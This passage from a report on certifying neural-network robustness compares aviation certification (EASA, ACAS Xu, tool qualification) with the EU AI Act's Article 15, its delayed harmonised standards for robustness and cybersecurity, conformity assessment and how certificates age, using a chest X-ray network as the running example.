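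Repeating the checks on the final hardware would help catch errors caused by a change in number format. The outline does not require adversarial or certified training, so a manufacturer can use any training method if the resulting model passes.

In a September 2026 conference paper on its approach, EASA (2026) likewise asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness testing and validation under normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. The paper gives no radius or minimum certified accuracy. EASA also asks for controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data, because a model's behaviour depends on its data and training. An authority can demand documents and audit access, so it needs a cryptographic proof of training less than an ordinary buyer does.

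EASA has also paid for research into how developers could meet such requirements. Its MLEAP project, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, studied representative data, generalisation and robustness. According to EASA, the test cases were air traffic speech recognition, visual maintenance inspection and a drone version of ACAS Xu. EASA has used the findings in its guidance and expects them to support its new rules and its work on the joint standard.

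In aviation, a manufacturer that relies on a tool's output without checking it must first show that the tool is reliable enough, a process called tool qualification. DO-178C is stricter about tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software than about tools that could only fail to detect one. By this logic, a training program would face stricter requirements than a verifier, because the weights produced in training become part of the aircraft.

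EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. Otherwise, the required qualification level depends on the risk. A manufacturer could therefore avoid qualifying a large verifier by having a small, qualified proof checker confirm its results.

### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Aviation's robustness evidence mainly concerns natural variation, such as sensor noise and unusual operating conditions. EASA's conference paper lists cyber threats among the problems to monitor after deployment but does not mention adversarial examples. Manufacturers handle deliberate interference mostly through a separate security process, which aims to keep attackers out of the aircraft's systems.

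A stability proof covers any change in a sensor reading up to a stated limit, whatever the cause. If engineers set that limit to match the sensor's normal errors, they have no reason to expect an attacker to stay within it.

Failure-rate targets do not apply to attacks either. A rate of one in a billion flight hours describes how often a dangerous combination of events occurs by chance, but an attacker who knows the combination can try to cause it on every flight.

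An attacker may not need an adversarial example to mislead a network. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, the test aircraft received the other aircraft's position through ADS-B, a radio broadcast with no built-in authentication. An attacker could transmit a false position, and even a perfectly stable network would then steer around an aircraft that was not there.

### What aviation has that other uses lack

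ACAS Xu's operating domain has known limits, but nobody can mathematically define the set of valid chest X-rays. A public chatbot's inputs have no comparable limits either, because users can type anything.

An approved aircraft network is also frozen. The manufacturer finishes training before certification, and a later change to the weights requires a new assessment. The hospital's developer could do the same, but improvements would be slower. Freezing a chatbot's weights is harder if its developers follow NIST's advice to keep updating its defences against new attacks.

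Aircraft also have backup systems, so the network does not have to meet the failure target alone. In the flight demonstration, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around the other aircraft. A separate program predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and chose one. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

Suppose a network gives a dangerous instruction once in 1,000 flight hours, and the backup fails to correct it once in a million cases. If the failures are independent, the combination causes an accident about once in a billion hours. A false ADS-B position would break this independence because both planners and the program that chooses between them would use it. A radiologist could be the backup at the hospital, but rereading every X-ray would remove much of the network's benefit. A chatbot has no backup once a patient has acted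 on its advice.

Aviation has an authority that can inspect the evidence, refuse approval and ground aircraft already in service. Cofer suggests starting with networks that have few inputs and networks whose failure matters little. The authority can judge both kinds with existing methods. A medical regulator can also keep a product off the market, but a network that reads X-rays fits neither category.

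## The EU AI Act and its robustness standards

In the European Union, a network that reads X-rays has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires some AI systems to be robust. The Act leaves the technical details to European standards. There is no robustness standard yet, and the cybersecurity standard, which covers adversarial examples, is still a draft.

### What Article 15 requires

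The duty applies to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs one, so the hospital's network is high-risk.

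Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it does not define an appropriate level. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system.

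The paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, in the next paragraph. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

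- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Most of what machine-learning researchers call robustness counts as cybersecurity in the Act. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal and technical terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The difference matters in practice because robustness and cybersecurity each get their own standard. Article 15 does not mention a radius, certified accuracy or adversarial training, and its words "where appropriate" let a provider argue that a particular measure does not suit its product.

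Some providers can also meet the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms this. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the hospital's supplier does not have this option.

### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. The European Commission asks CEN-CENELEC to write the standard, compares the published text with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system built to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, as the Commission notes in its request for the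 AI Act standards.

Suppose an inspector doubts that the X-ray network is robust enough. Without a cited standard, the provider has to argue that, say, 60% accuracy under attack is appropriate for chest X-rays. If a cited standard set the minimum at 55% and prescribed the attack, the provider could show the test results instead. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own accuracy target and choice of attack.

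### When a provider may assess itself

For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, whether or not it applies harmonised standards. Providers of biometric systems can choose to do so only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which are rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

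Products in the main part of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. Some of these laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers skip the notified body if they apply harmonised standards. The amended AI Act allows this only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Until the EU has such standards or specifications for robustness and cybersecurity, manufacturers cannot use this option.

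The medical device rules require a notified body for most diagnostic software, so the hospital's supplier needs one regardless of the AI Act. Notified bodies already approved for medical devices may also assess compliance with the AI requirements, if the authority has checked that they have the necessary competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Parliament and Council also introduced codes for the types of AI each body may assess, including one for systems that process images and video. The codes don't specify which attack or verifier a body should run.

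A provider that assesses itself signs a declaration of conformity and receives no certificate from an outside assessor. A buyer may therefore have a valid declaration for a product whose robustness no outsider has examined.

### The missing robustness standard

According to sources from 2025 and early 2026, Part 2 of the draft European standard prEN 18229 covers both accuracy and robustness. The working group reviewed the last objections to this draft in late January 2026 and was about to send it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

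The standard now has five parts. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 and, on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, robustness as Part 5. Work on Parts 4 and 5 began on 4 August 2026, and neither project's page lists a draft.

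Some of the confusion comes from DIN's catalogue, where the page for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" but the summary describes transparency. Anyone who orders that draft to learn about robustness will probably receive the wrong text.

The table shows the state of the relevant standards in early December 2026.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
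| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples and poisoning | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed |

Until the standards are ready, providers can use national guidance. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to robustness that uses the same four properties as ISO/IEC 24029. One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false complaints. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks that the system responds consistently.

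This is a reasonable test for ordinary variation but a weak one for attacks. In a 200-word complaint, the tester would change ten words at random, while an attacker would look for the ten that mislead the system most. The guide recommends making such local checks as extensive as possible.

### What the cybersecurity draft contains

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, supports the paragraph of Article 15 that mentions adversarial examples, and its scope repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition doesn't specify a norm or radius. The redrawn chest X-rays that Pal's group showed to clinicians might not count as small perturbations, but they could still fall under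 model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

One clause deals with measures against adversarial attacks. Another deals with adversarial testing and covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A separate clause lists the events in a system's life that trigger testing.

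CEN-CENELEC publishes the draft's introduction, first definitions and table of contents for free and sells the full text. The free pages give no minimum accuracy under attack and do not require adversarial or certified training. Any threshold would be in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria".

The draft's principles suggest that a single pass mark for all systems is unlikely. Providers can use alternatives where "specific techniques are not reasonably attainable" and justify them in the technical documentation. The draft also "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". According to its scope, however, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate.

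A developer could use the first principle to avoid certified training. Certified training lowers clean accuracy, so the developer might argue that it is not reasonably attainable and restrict access to the hospital's image files instead. That could be a sensible decision, but the hospital would have a documented justification rather than a proof of robustness.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025, a civil society organisation complained about how the EU develops these standards. The International Ombudsman Institute summarises the complaint in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The organisation argued that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the texts, that they do not publish the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

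Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. The case record appears alongside the reply from the European Commission (2026). On 27 November, a notice on her website, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), announced that she had asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the bodies developing the EU's AI standards.

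Transparency matters here because choosing a robustness level is partly a political decision. A high minimum protects patients against attacks but may force developers to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the committee's discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot see who argued for which balance.

### Why quality management came first

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, concerns how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, in support of Article 17 of the Act. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* also lists the management of resources and clear responsibilities for managers and staff.

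Even this standard failed to win enough support in its first consultation, measured both by the number of countries and by their population. The draft had received 1,288 comments when the consultation closed in January 2026. The committee then spent five days in London on the disputed points. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

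Process requirements are easier to agree on because the same questions apply to any company. An auditor can ask makers of X-ray software and hiring software whether they have a written test procedure, who approves a release and where they keep records. Both can give good answers without changing their models.

There is no common form for stating a robustness level. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The relevant disturbances vary with the use, the data and the model. The planned standards apply across all sectors and do not yet offer technical options at that level of detail, although the Commission's request recognises the need for such options.

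On CIFAR-10, several networks would meet a rule requiring 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, but none would meet it at 8/255. A committee that set the rule low enough for every sector would hardly constrain anyone, and it would have to revise the rule whenever attacks or training methods improved.

A single sector could agree on a level of robustness more easily. The amended Act requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. A medical standard of this kind could set a perturbation radius, an attack and a minimum for chest X-rays. The layered framework in *Lost in Vagueness* takes a similar approach by building the context of use into the standards.

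A quality-management certificate guarantees little about the model. If the developer's manual requires a projected gradient attack on every release, an auditor can confirm that an engineer ran the attack, recorded the result and had a manager approve it. Even if the network kept only 30% accuracy under the attack, the developer has followed the manual unless it sets a minimum. The network would have to meet Article 15 separately.

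### The delay to 2027 and 2028

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The robustness standard will miss that target.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, including the X-ray network.

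A developer that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a network before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption gives developers a reason to leave old models unchanged. If someone discovers a new attack in 2029, a developer would keep the exemption by doing nothing, but could lose it and face a full assessment after redesigning the network to resist the attack.

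The requirements for medical devices may also change before 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify where a product law already provides equivalent protection, and it can then limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15.

### How a conformity certificate ages

A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for a product in Annex I and at most four for a use in Annex III. A substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

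Legal and mathematical certificates therefore expire in different circumstances:

| Event | Pointwise certificates | Accuracy measured under attack | Conformity certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the network | No longer apply to the new weights | Needs measuring again | Stays valid unless the change is a substantial modification |
| A stronger attack appears within the certified radius | Remain true | May turn out to be too high | Stays valid unless the assessor suspends or withdraws it |
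| Attackers make changes outside the radius | Remain true but give no protection | Does not cover these attacks | Stays valid unless the assessor suspends or withdraws it |
| The hospital buys a new X-ray machine | Do not cover the new images | May differ on the new images | Stays valid if the machine fits the intended purpose |

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is the hardest case. Suppose it raises a model's clean accuracy from 90% to 92% but lowers its certified accuracy from 63% to 41%. Whether the model still complies with Article 15 depends on what level of accuracy and robustness is appropriate. Without a standard that defines this level, two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

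Planning the changes in advance avoids some of this uncertainty. The developer could state in the first assessment that it will retrain the network every month on new X-rays and release a version only if its certified accuracy stays above 60%. The notified body would then approve the procedure as well as the first set of weights, and monthly updates within the plan would need new proofs but not a new certificate.

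The hospital might also fine-tune the network on its own patients' X-rays. If this amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider and takes over the legal duties. The amendment requires the original developer to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

A new attack does not change the product, so it does not count as a modification. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must still correct or withdraw it, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Both steps are hard to enforce if nobody has defined how much accuracy a system may lose under attack. NIST's case for continuous monitoring is strongest here, because a certificate can remain valid for years after a better attack appears.

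### What buyers read into certificates

Experience with ordinary security certificates suggests that buyers will overlook this ageing. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in Czechia. Her team studied products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security, and FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities the team matched to certified products became public after the products were certified.

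This figure shows that a valid certificate is weak evidence that a product has no known vulnerabilities today. It does not show that the assessors did poor work, because products stay in use for years after certification, which gives researchers more time to find flaws.

According to Bakhtina, people tend to think "certified" means that a product meets every necessary criterion. A Common Criteria certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined a particular version and configuration against the vendor's own security claims. The documents are often around 100 pages long, and a purchasing manager may need more than an hour to find the product version, the threats considered and the parts left out of the evaluation. Readers also cannot tell from the document whether the certificate is still active. Bakhtina's account of buyers is based on her experience rather than a survey. Cullen's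 group feared similar misunderstandings about robustness certificates.

AI certificates could be easier to misread than certificates for ordinary software. A buyer of ordinary software can compare version numbers, but the developer of an online AI system may change its weights without changing the product's name. If a hospital's certificate identified the network by a hash of its weights, the hospital could check in seconds whether it was still running the version the assessor examined.
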